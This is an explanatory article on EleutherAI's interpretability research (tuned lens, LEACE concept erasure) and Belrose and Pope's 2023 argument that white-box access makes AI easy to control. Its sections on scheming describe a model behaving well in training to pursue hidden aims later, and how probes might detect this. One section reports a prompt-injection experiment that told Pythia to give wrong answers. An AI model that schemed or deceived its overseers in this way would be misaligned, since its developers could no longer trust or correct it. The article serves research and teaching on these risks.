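# White-box control and EleutherAI's interpretability research

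## EleutherAI's interpretability team and the terms of the debate

White-box control is the idea that people can steer an artificial neural network by working directly on its internals, instead of only rewarding or correcting its outputs. Anyone who has a network's files can read and change every number in it. In 2023 Nora Belrose, head of interpretability at the non-profit lab EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, argued that this access makes AI comparatively easy to control. Belrose's team was building tools for interpretability, the research that tries to explain what the numbers inside a network represent and do, in the same years, but optimism about control does not fully explain why those tools were built.

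### The lab and the people

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord chat server that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, a large language model whose weights OpenAI had not published. By its own account, the group released the Pile, a huge collection of training text, at the end of 2020, and the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in early 2022 and was for a time the largest open-source language model.

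The group nearly fell apart that spring. Leahy and Black left to start Conjecture, a company working on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people want), and Gao joined OpenAI. Stella Biderman, who had studied mathematics, philosophy and computer science, spent the summer planning to rebuild the collective as a research institute with paid staff. The group incorporated as a non-profit in early 2023. Biderman is its executive director, and it now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators.

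By then the lab had less reason to train big models. At the end of 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B was only in a three-way tie for sixth among freely available models, and EleutherAI wrote in its second retrospective that it could at last do the research it had wanted the models for. Belrose's team grew out of this change between the second half of 2022 and early 2023, and has no obvious founding date. Early in 2022, Biderman, Igor Ostrovsky and a blogger known as Nostalgebraist had developed the tuned lens, a method that turns the activity in a middle layer of a language model into a prediction of the next word. The project stalled when Ostrovsky started a company and the others were busy. Belrose took over to finish it, and it grew into several projects, including one on detecting "deceptive-like" behaviour. EleutherAI's *Staff* page now lists two other researchers on the team, David Johnston and Gonçalo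 Paulo.

Pope studied physics and applied mathematics at the University of Rochester and began graduate work at Oregon State in 2019, worried about where AI was heading. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024), research on how tiny edits to a film review can reverse a model's classification of it helped to calm him. Daniel Filan introduced him on the podcast AXRP (2023) as a leading researcher behind shard theory, an approach to alignment that looks for similarities between AI training and how a person learns over a lifetime.

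Pope was part of EleutherAI's community and co-authored a paper with Belrose, but he was probably never on staff. The lab's current staff page does not list him, though he could have held a post earlier. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) gives Belrose's affiliation as EleutherAI and Pope's as Oregon State, and the university's profile of him from the same month mentions no job at the lab. The retrospective quotes him among "our members", praising the group for being "wrong in interesting and useful ways", but membership is loose, since the lab says its Discord server does not strongly distinguish employees from volunteers and collaborators.

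### What it means to read and write a network

A network small enough to work through by hand shows what there is to read. It has one input x, two hidden units A and B, and one output y:

A = max(0, 0.5x)
B = max(0, −1x)
y = 3A + 2B

The multipliers 0.5, −1, 3 and 2 are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. A and B are activations, which the network computes again for each input. For x = 2, A is 1, B is 0 and y is 3.

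Suppose the right answer for x = 2 is 5. A loss measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the squared error, here (3 − 5)² = 4. The gradient for each weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, starts at the output and works backwards using the chain rule. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 per unit of y. The outer weight 3 multiplies A, which is 1, so its gradient is −4 × 1 = −4. The inner weight 0.5 affects y through the input 2 and the outer weight 3, so its gradient is −4 × 3 × 2 = −24.

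Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the weight 0.5 becomes 0.74 and the weight 3 becomes 3.04. The output for x = 2 rises to about 4.5, and the loss falls from 4 to about 0.25. Training a language model repeats this step many times, on billions of weights at once, with a loss that measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can then train the model further using other scores, such as human ratings of its answers.

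The step leaves unit B's two weights unchanged because B's activation for x = 2 is zero, which makes their gradients zero. If the training examples are all positive numbers, no step will correct what the network does at x = −2, where B is 2 and the output is 4. Anyone with the file can see B's weights the whole time, but even in a network with four weights, that access does not provide a training signal to correct them.

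Reading means running a model on some text and saving each layer's activations to search them for patterns. Writing can mean changing the weights, as gradient descent does, or overwriting an activation during a run. Setting A to zero when x = 2 changes the output from 3 to 0, which shows that the whole output came from A for that input. In a real model, each layer produces thousands of unlabeled activations for every word or word fragment. Belrose and Pope use "white box" to mean that researchers have this access, whether or not they understand what the numbers mean.

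### Why outsiders need the weights

Researchers need a model's weights to record its activations or compute gradients, so they cannot do either when a company serves the model over the internet and returns only text. EleutherAI gives this restriction as a reason for its existence. It regards the technology as promising and potentially dangerous, and wants independent researchers to be able to study it.

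Published weights show only the end of training. Studying how a model got there also requires the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. EleutherAI offered partially trained checkpoints of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked but, by its own count, received no serious requests. It then built Pythia, a suite of models for studying training, and released it in December 2022. The models ranged from 19 million to 13 billion parameters by EleutherAI's original count. Within a week, two papers had cited them and a dozen people had written to EleutherAI. Mozilla's *Stella Biderman* puts the number of published checkpoints at over 140.

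Belrose and colleagues used such checkpoints in an experiment that bears on the control debate. They trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on doctored ones at many points in training. In one test, they adjusted the images of one class so that each pixel's range of values matched another class. A dog edited towards "goldfish" still looks like a dog to a person, but between roughly steps 16 and 4,096 of training, the networks tended to label edited images as the class whose pixel statistics they matched. The effect peaked around step 512 and faded later in training. The team also ran Pythia language model checkpoints on artificial text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens (words or word fragments) or of adjacent pairs. The models' loss on this text fell early, then rose, and fell again once they had learned to use patterns in the preceding text.

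The results support the view that networks learn simple regularities before complicated ones. This is an example of inductive bias, a training method's tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Belrose's case for optimism depends on a bias of this general kind. But pixel averages and word-pair counts are very different from an AI's aims, and the networks in the experiment later learned the complicated regularities too.

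Open weights also let anyone modify a model. A person who downloads one can train away its safeguards as easily as a researcher can study them. If an argument that AI is easy to control is sound, it applies to anyone who has the weights. EleutherAI now runs a research programme on safeguards that remain useful when anyone can inspect and fine-tune the model.

### Scheming

The debate centres on a failure called scheming, or deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later. This is narrower than lying or making mistakes. A schemer has aims its developers did not intend, has worked out that they would correct it if it behaved badly now, and behaves well for that reason. An honest model behaves well because it has the aims its developers wanted, or at least none that conflict with them.

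People worry about scheming because good behaviour would not tell the two apart. Bayes's rule makes the point exact. The odds that a model is a schemer, after a test, equal the odds before the test multiplied by a ratio: how probable the result is if the model is a schemer, divided by how probable it is if the model is honest. A competent schemer passes whenever an honest model would, so the ratio is about 1. Someone who began at odds of 1 to 9 is still at 1 to 9 after a thousand flawless tests. (A clumsy schemer would slip now and then, and testing would catch it.)

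That leaves two ways to make progress. One is to argue about the starting odds, or which kind of model training tends to produce. The other is to find evidence that does differ between the two cases, and the obvious place to look is the model's internals. Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, flagged 80% of schemers and 10% of honest models. One flag would multiply the odds of scheming by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9, which is a probability of about 47%. These percentages are invented, and measuring real ones would require known schemers to test the probe on.

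Belrose thinks training itself provides most of the control over a model. In her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, she called gradient descent "almost impossible to trick" because its computation takes in everything that goes on inside the network. She argued that gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well, and that a secret plan to harm people would not improve a model's ratings, so gradient descent would almost surely make such a plan less likely.

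As the small network above illustrates, if two networks give the right output on every training example, both have zero squared error and every weight in both has zero gradient, whatever their hidden units compute. Gradient descent then does not favour either. Large models rarely reach zero loss, however, and Belrose's claim is about which solution training reaches in the first place. Even so, a schemer's plan is by definition what produces its good behaviour, so training cannot simply remove the plan without raising the loss. Her claim therefore requires training to find a simpler way to produce the same behaviour.

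### Whose optimism

This optimism was not official policy at EleutherAI. Belrose and Pope published the essay most associated with it, "AI is easy to control", on their own website, AI Optimists. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply from a self-described pessimist, reports that Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Belrose had written in the pause essay that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could be substantially more aligned than it was. Pope went further in a later debate with Liron Shapira, saying that alignment "has been basically solved".

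The lab's own statements express more worry. In EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, its leaders describe a field so unsettled that it is difficult to commit to any one strategy. They promise to check that their projects, including those that look like alignment work, do not raise existential risk on balance. When Leahy stepped down, he wrote in EleutherAI's announcement of the new institute that the problem was "still far from being solved". He then took a seat on the institute's board.

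The two sides share an ambition. Hugging Face's *Nora Belrose* page lists her interest as "Building tools to read & control the minds of AI systems", and the lab likewise says it wants more understanding and control of such systems. They differ over how hard this is. EleutherAI's *Interpretability* page justifies reading a model's knowledge from its activations on the ground that people will not always be able to check what smarter models tell them. This argument for building probes starts from a danger, and a researcher who thought control would be very hard could accept it.

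The two questions to settle are whether full access to a network's internals makes AI easy to control, and whether Belrose's belief that it does guided the methods her team built. The dates give some reason to doubt that her belief guided the methods. The tuned lens existed as an idea before she joined the project, and the paper on it came out in March 2023, according to the page *Nora Belrose* at FAR AI, a safety research group. In the pause essay, published that September, she wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had yet set out the white-box argument in writing. She may have held the view for some time before she wrote it down. But in the retrospective, the reason she gave for valuing EleutherAI was its openness. She strongly disagreed with alignment researchers who thought that publishing models and results was bad for the world, and she was glad to see an open lab take up interpretability.

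## The tuned lens and linear concept erasure, 2023

In June 2023, Belrose and her co-authors followed the tuned lens, their method for reading a language model's middle layers, with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method for editing activations. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents linear classifiers from detecting a chosen concept, such as a person's gender. Both methods work on models that have already been trained.

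### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update F from the vector h and adds it:

h_next = h + F(h)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

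Because layers only add to the vector, the final vector equals the vector at any middle layer plus all later updates. In 2020 Nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which leaves out those later updates and applies the unembedding directly to the vector at a middle layer. It worked reasonably well on GPT-2, and its predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final output from one layer to the next.

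The logit lens did much worse on several later models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top guess was often just the last token the model had read. Even where the guesses looked sensible, they were biased. An unbiased lens would give each word the same average probability over many texts as the model's final layer does, even if it was wrong about particular words. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions match. By the same measure, the final outputs of EleutherAI's Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

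This bias is a problem for interpreting the sequence of guesses as updates to the model's prediction. If the lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, the probability of "the" will rise in later layers regardless of the input text, because of the lens's error rather than the model's computation.

The tuned lens corrects two faults. The updates that the logit lens leaves out do not average to zero, so omitting them shifts the vector, and a learned constant b makes up for the shift. Different layers also represent the same information in different coordinates, so the unembedding misreads early layers. A learned matrix A translates from one layer's coordinates to those of the last layer. For each layer ℓ,

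tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The researchers froze the model and trained A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. They used the model's output as the target, instead of the true next word, so that training would not push the lens to learn anything about language that the model did not know. Training started with A equal to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of lenses took under an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

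On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model in the study, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth and was much less biased. A lens trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. Compared with a lens trained on Vicuna itself, its predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output on ordinary text, and the researchers found no significant difference on chat data. They suggested using the lens to monitor how fine-tuning changes a model's representations.

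### Causal tests and malicious prompts

A probe can pick up a pattern in the activations that the model never uses. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the vector that most influenced the lens's prediction. They erased a direction by replacing its value with the average over the dataset, measured how much the prediction changed, and looked for the next most influential direction at right angles to those already found. Then they erased the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model.

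In a further test on Pythia 160M, the team replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with those from a different, randomly chosen text, to see whether the model's prediction and the lens's prediction changed in the same way. The two predictions tended to shift together, more so in later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. These tests are good evidence that the lens relies on features the model relies on. They don't show whether the model had already reached the lens's prediction at that layer or the lens had learned to anticipate the remaining layers.

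The most safety-relevant use was detecting prompt injection, an attack in which text fed to a model includes a command to ignore its instructions. The team ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to print a wrong answer. They recorded how the probability of each answer changed across the layers and trained outlier detectors on normal prompts only. The table gives results for one of the two detectors. A score of 1 means the detector always ranked an attacked prompt as more unusual than a normal one, and 0.5 is chance. The baseline uses no lens and measures how unusual the activations of a single middle layer are.

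| Task | Model's accuracy, normal → attacked | Tuned lens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens detected attacks perfectly or almost perfectly on five of the nine tasks. But the baseline did as well on most tasks, and clearly beat the lens on SciQ and on MC TACO, where it scored 1.00 against the lens's 0.68. The experiment shows that a successful attack leaves traces inside the model, but gives little reason to think that finding them requires a tuned lens.

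The lens also extended an earlier finding about prompts that contain wrongly answered examples. With these prompts, the accuracy of guesses read from BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. Better answers could be read from inside the model than from its output, which is the kind of gap that researchers use truth probes to find.

The paper's stated purpose is to understand "how model predictions are refined layer by layer". It mentions danger only when describing prompt injection, which can make models behave in "unexpected or dangerous ways". Its introduction does not argue that AI will be either easy or hard to control.

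### What the lens reads, according to later work

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think that the tuned lens does anticipate later layers. It introduced an alternative, the Jacobian lens, which also uses one matrix per layer followed by the unembedding. The researchers calculate each matrix by averaging, over a thousand prompts, how a tiny change to a middle layer's vector would change the final vectors at the same and later tokens, rather than training it to match the model's output. The lens identifies words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

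Suppose a middle layer holds the name of a basketball player and later layers retrieve the sport. Since the name and the sport nearly always go together, a matrix trained to match the end of the computation can learn to turn the name into "basketball" before the model has retrieved it. The reviewer whom Anthropic invited to comment on its work made this argument in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. The Jacobian lens, by contrast, stays closer to what the vector holds at that layer, because a tiny nudge to the name is too small to set off the later retrieval. Training on the model's own output, the precaution taken in 2023, keeps the tuned lens from learning information the model never computes, but it can still learn information the model computes only later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, cites evidence that the tuned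 lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

The same trade-off shows up in practical comparisons. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested how well each lens picks the layer at which to add a steering vector, which pushes a model towards some behaviour. The researchers used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found the best layer by trying all 26. In four of five families of tasks, the older logit lens picked that layer or one nearly as good, while the tuned lens did so in one. For analogies, the tuned lens was three layers off, and steering there had 8% of the best achievable effect. *LatentLens* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens by at most 1.8 percentage points for one pair of models and did worse for the other three.

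The 2023 results still hold. The tuned lens is still better at predicting a model's final output from a middle layer, which is what it is trained to do. Detecting something that a model represents internally but will not output requires a different method, and Anthropic's researchers do not think even their own lens is enough to monitor a model.

### When a linear classifier has nothing to find

Belrose and colleagues (2023) had a different motive for *LEACE*, writing that preventing a system from using a concept is "important for fairness and interpretability". For fairness, an employer might want software that ranks job applicants to ignore gender. In interpretability, researchers remove a concept from a model's activations and see what the model can no longer do.

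The paper's central definition is linear guardedness. Let X be an activation vector and Z a label, such as the gender of the person a text describes. A linear predictor takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant. X linearly guards Z if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best predictor that always gives the same answer. This must hold for every convex loss, including squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for training linear classifiers.

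Checking every predictor and every loss would be impossible, but the team proved that one simple condition is equivalent: every activation must have zero covariance with the label. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above or below their averages together. If Z is 1 for one class and 0 for the other, then

Cov(X, Z) = P(Z = 1) × (mean of X when Z = 1 − overall mean of X)

so zero covariance means that both classes have the same average activation vector.

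Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output on the class's average vector. Classes that share an average vector therefore share an average output. With a convex loss, the predictor's average loss over each class is at least as high as the loss at that output, so a predictor that always gave that output would do at least as well.

Equal averages are also necessary. For two classes, the best constant predictor always gives the probability p = P(Z = 1). With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for its weights is the average of (p − Z)X, which equals −Cov(X, Z). If the class averages differ, this covariance is not zero, and a small step of gradient descent produces a linear predictor with lower loss than the constant one.

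### The smallest edit

Many edits give zero covariance, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE picks the edit with the smallest average squared change among all those that multiply the vector by a matrix and add a constant. Its formula is

edited x = x − W⁺QW(x − mean of X)

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Q keeps only the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation.

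Suppose, for example, that two uncorrelated activations, x₁ and x₂, have mean zero and variances 4 and 1, so their covariance matrix is diag(4, 1). The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its covariances with the activations are (1, 0.5). Because the label is balanced, these covariances are also the average activations for the +1 class, and the averages for the −1 class are (−1, −0.5).

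Whitening divides x₁ by its standard deviation, 2, and leaves x₂ alone, so W = diag(0.5, 1). The covariances with the label become (0.5, 0.5). Projecting onto that direction uses Q = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]. Undoing the whitening gives W⁺QW = [[0.5, 1], [0.25, 0.5]], and subtracting this from the identity matrix leaves the eraser:

P = [[0.5, −1], [−0.25, 0.5]]

Applying P to the old covariances gives the new ones:

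0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0
−0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0

Both class averages are now at the origin, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way would give the same answer for every input.

No smaller edit works. Let u = x₁/2 and v = x₂ be the whitened activations, and let s = (u + v)/√2 and d = (u − v)/√2. These are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1, and only s covaries with the label. The original activations are x₁ = √2 s + √2 d and x₂ = (s − d)/√2. A linear eraser has to remove all of s from both, which produces an average squared change of 2 in x₁ and 0.5 in x₂. Changing d as well would only add to this, so the minimum is 2.5. P achieves it, since it turns x₁ into √2 d and x₂ into −d/√2. The general proof uses the same approach in more dimensions. It minimizes the change in each activation separately, so the same edit remains the smallest even if some activations are weighted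 more than others.

Earlier methods removed the vector's component along the line between the class averages. That also gives zero covariance, but in this example the average squared change is 3.4. If the true label of each input is known, the change can be even smaller than with LEACE. Subtracting (1, 0.5) from each +1 example and adding it to each −1 example gives a squared change of 1.25. The team derived a version of LEACE for this case.

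### How the concept can survive

The proof does not cover nonlinear classifiers. The following points, equally likely within each class, have the same averages, variances and covariances as the worked example.

| Label | Original points (x₁, x₂) | After the eraser |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | (2, −1), (4, 0) | (2, −1) |
| +1 | (−2, 1), (0, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| −1 | (−2, −1), (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

After erasure the two classes have the same average, but the +1 examples are spread out and the −1 examples are all at the origin. The rule "answer +1 if x₁² is greater than 1" is always right. Even the linear rule "answer +1 if x₁ is greater than 1" is right for 75% of examples, which is better than guessing. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses, not accuracy.

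A neural network can apply such a rule with two hidden units, one computing max(0, x₁) and the other max(0, −x₁). Their sum is the absolute value of x₁, which is 2 for every +1 example and 0 for every −1 example, so a linear classifier could detect the concept again one layer after the edit. An exact guarantee that linear classifiers can't detect a concept in one layer's activations therefore doesn't ensure that the network can't use it.

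### Removing grammar from every layer

The team tested LEACE on the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. Of the methods they compared, only LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit, and it ran about a hundred times faster than its closest rival. A classifier that predicted professions from the edited activations was 77.3% accurate, down from 79.3% before the edit. The typical gap between men and women in how often it correctly recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, so about two thirds of the improvement disappeared.

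"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" introduced concept scrubbing, which erases a concept throughout a network. It runs LEACE on the first layer's activations, passes the edited vectors to the next layer, fits a new eraser to that layer's output, and continues through the last layer. The order matters because each edit changes the activations of every later layer, so erasers fitted to the unedited model might fail to remove the concept.

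The team scrubbed information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from LLaMA and Pythia models and measured the models' loss when predicting text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, and lower is better. For comparison, they erased the same number of random directions and ran SAL, an earlier erasure method. The last column is the loss from guessing tokens by their overall frequency, without using context.

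| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues took this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The random control supports this interpretation, since erasing the same number of arbitrary directions did almost nothing. SAL's larger losses also show that a cruder eraser would have exaggerated the concept's importance. But after LEACE, the three Pythia models in the table did worse than a guesser that ignores context. A model that had lost only information about grammar could still have used word frequencies. These models probably failed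 to do so because the edits accumulated over many layers and gave later layers activations unlike those in training. In early runs, a related problem had occurred at some layers, where the vectors grew until the program produced invalid numbers, and the team had to mix in some of the older kind of projection to stop it.

The paper calls for tests on concepts much narrower than parts of speech. If those succeed, it proposes building scrubbing into training itself, which might produce networks "subject to *conceptual constraints*". This is the closest the paper comes to a proposal for controlling AI, but it also warns that gradient descent might get around the constraint by encoding the concept in a completely nonlinear way. Belrose's later essay treats gradient descent's access to everything inside a network as an advantage for the developer, whereas here that access could defeat an edit the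 developer had made.

### Successors to LEACE in 2026

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tries to remove what LEACE leaves. It uses LEACE to equalise the class averages, then removes the directions in which the classes differ most in spread, the difference that revealed the label in the six-point example. It then repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the activations so that the probe fails, keeping them close to activations that real inputs produce. The paper tests its methods in 119 settings, including 13 language models, and the full version erased more than the strongest competing method under the same limits on damage to other information. That damage can still be large. In the six-point example, the points all lie on one line after LEACE, so removing the difference in spread along that line would also remove all other information.

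In 2026, researchers had language-model agents invent erasure algorithms under fixed experimental limits. Some of these algorithms beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with edits just as small.

In 2023 the LEACE team conjectured that no practical method could hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless someone knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, by Simai, Ravfogel (who also worked on LEACE) and Shaham (2026), trains one network to produce an erased vector and another to rebuild the original from the erased vector and the concept's value. It proves that if the erased vector is statistically independent of the concept and the rebuilding is perfect, no classifier can recover the concept from the erased vector, which keeps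 all the other information. The method did better than its competitors in practice, but the proof does not refute the conjecture, because it assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activations and does not show that training will ever reach the ideal.

Linear erasure can also fail against linear classifiers applied within a subgroup. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that share activations computed from chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. The activations also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, as many patients with a collapsed lung do. After LEACE, a linear classifier applied to all patients together was worse at detecting tubes than one given only the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a linear classifier could still detect the tubes.

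He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose an eraser makes patients with and without tubes look the same on average within each diagnosis. Over all patients, the average vectors of the two groups then differ by

(difference in their rates of collapsed lung) × (difference between the average vectors of the two diagnoses)

LEACE requires this product to be zero. If tubes and diagnoses are associated, it can only achieve this by giving both diagnoses the same average vector, which removes the linear signal that the hospitals wanted to share. Tests on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities' faces found leakage within groups in all four vision models. The paper's own version of LEACE erases within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the lost accuracy at detecting collapsed lungs while leaking about as much within each diagnosis as LEACE did.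 *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports a similar problem in the biographies data from the original LEACE experiments, where most erasure methods passed the overall linear test but still leaked a good deal within groups.

### Steering as a special case

LEACE is also relevant to control, though its paper did not emphasize this. People who steer a model usually take the difference between its average activations with and without some concept, such as toxic language. They can add this vector to the activations or remove the component of each activation that lies along it. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proved that removal is a special case of LEACE when the activations have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlations with each other. The whitening step then does nothing, so LEACE reduces to the same projection.

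Real activations are not like this. In the worked example, deleting along the difference of averages is the right-angled projection. It removes the covariance but changes the activations more than necessary, by 3.4 compared with LEACE's 2.5. Adding the same steering vector to every input shifts both classes equally and leaves their covariance with the label unchanged, so it can change what a model does without making the concept any harder to detect.

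Gaintseva and colleagues also adapted the formula to swap a concept for its opposite, by subtracting twice as much as LEACE does. In the example, the matrix becomes [[0, −2], [−0.5, 0]], which sends the +1 average (1, 0.5) to (−1, −0.5), the original −1 average. Developers can build such edits into a model's weights, so running the model takes no extra computation. As with LEACE, the proof covers only how activations covary with a label at the edited layer, and researchers need experiments to find out how the rest of the network responds.

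## The white-box argument, September to November 2023

In September 2023, three months after the LEACE paper, Belrose published the white-box argument in an essay for an online debate about pausing AI development. She opposed a pause, and Pope also contributed an essay. Oregon State University reports that Pope won the $50,000 first prize that month in an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. In his entry, he argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI suddenly becomes far more capable and its values diverge from human ones. In November, he and Belrose published "AI is easy to control".

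### The argument in steps

Belrose starts from the fact that nobody gets a complex system right the first time. People need a feedback loop: they evaluate what the system does, choose a correction and carry it out. Her argument that this loop works much better for neural networks than for people or animals has eight steps:

1. Scientists cannot observe most of what happens in a living brain. EEG and fMRI scans pick up only coarse signals, and implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of its 86 billion neurons.
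2. Parents and animal trainers therefore have to work from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments. Most people turn out reasonably pro-social, but an intervention can backfire, as when a child rebels.
3. A neural network is a computer program, so developers can read and change any part of it at almost no cost.
4. Backpropagation uses this access to find the best direction in which to change every weight, for any score the developers choose.
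5. The calculation takes in everything the AI "thinks", which makes gradient descent "almost impossible to trick".
6. Gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well. A secret plan to kill people does not help an AI earn good ratings, so training will almost surely make such a plan less likely.
7. An animal's reward system also changes its neural circuits directly, using simple rules. Crude as this is, it reliably gives people lasting motives such as empathy and parental instinct.
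8. Developers should therefore be able to align AI of at least human level with similarly simple rewards.

The first four steps imply that AI is easier to shape than a child, but not that it is easy to shape. Belrose partly addresses this by pointing out that the outside methods already work well on people. If weak tools mostly succeed, stronger ones should do better. This assumes that a network is no harder to shape than a child would be with equally good tools, and a child is born with drives that a network lacks. To rule out scheming, the argument relies on the claim that training removes secret plans.

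Following the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, she sets a modest standard for success, counting an assistant as aligned if it tries its hardest to do what its operator wants, even if it makes mistakes. On this view, a model that a user tricks into saying something harmful has a robustness problem but may still be aligned. She also warns that too much training against manipulation could lead a model to treat people as adversaries.

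The argument also assumes that developers have time to iterate. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps in AI capabilities, after which people might be unable to correct a system much smarter than they are. She considered such jumps unlikely unless a badly designed pause caused one by letting better hardware accumulate while software research stopped.

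### What access gives the optimiser

Read-write access to a model greatly reduces the computation needed to work out how to change its weights, because it allows backpropagation. Someone who could change the weights and see the model's score, but not run backpropagation, could find the best direction for the next step by nudging each weight in turn and running the model again. For a model with 12 billion weights, such as the largest Pythia model, that would take about 12 billion runs. Backpropagation finds the same direction with about as much computation as three runs.

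They could instead try random changes and keep the ones that help. In his essay for the debate, Pope described natural selection among AIs as this kind of search and called it much weaker per step than gradient descent. With 12 billion weights, a small random step changes the score, on average, by about seven millionths as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it makes the score worse.

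This part of the argument holds even if nobody knows what any of the weights do. But it covers only the last two parts of the feedback loop, choosing a correction and carrying it out. Developers still have to notice that something is wrong. If they can't tell a scheming model from an honest one, they can't give backpropagation a score that favours the honest one.

### What counts as simple

Belrose's premise that training favours simple solutions leaves open what makes a solution simple. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had argued that simplicity could favour schemers. He reasoned that an enormous number of goals would give an AI a reason to do well in training, so the simplest network might have some arbitrary goal and work out, as it runs, how to score well.

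Pope replied that deep learning is actually biased toward short circuits, meaning computations that pass through few layers. In a ten-layer model, a ten-step circuit fits in only one way, with one step per layer, but a five-step circuit whose steps can skip layers fits in 252 ways, so many more settings of the weights contain the shorter circuit. Reasoning from an arbitrary goal to the behaviour that trainers reward presumably takes more steps than producing that behaviour directly, which would put schemers at a disadvantage.

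The disadvantage is smaller for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as leading models now do. The limit on depth applies to each pass through the layers, so a model that can use its earlier output can spread a long computation over thousands of passes. Pope's reply also relies on counting possible networks, a kind of argument he and Belrose examined much more critically in 2024.

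### Reward systems as crude white-box training

The most original part of Belrose's essay is the comparison with animal reward systems. A parent can only influence what a child sees and feels, but the child's own reward system acts directly on neural connections. Its signals are easy to trick and simple enough for the genome to encode. Even so, people everywhere end up with empathy, parental instincts and a desire for revenge when others harm them.

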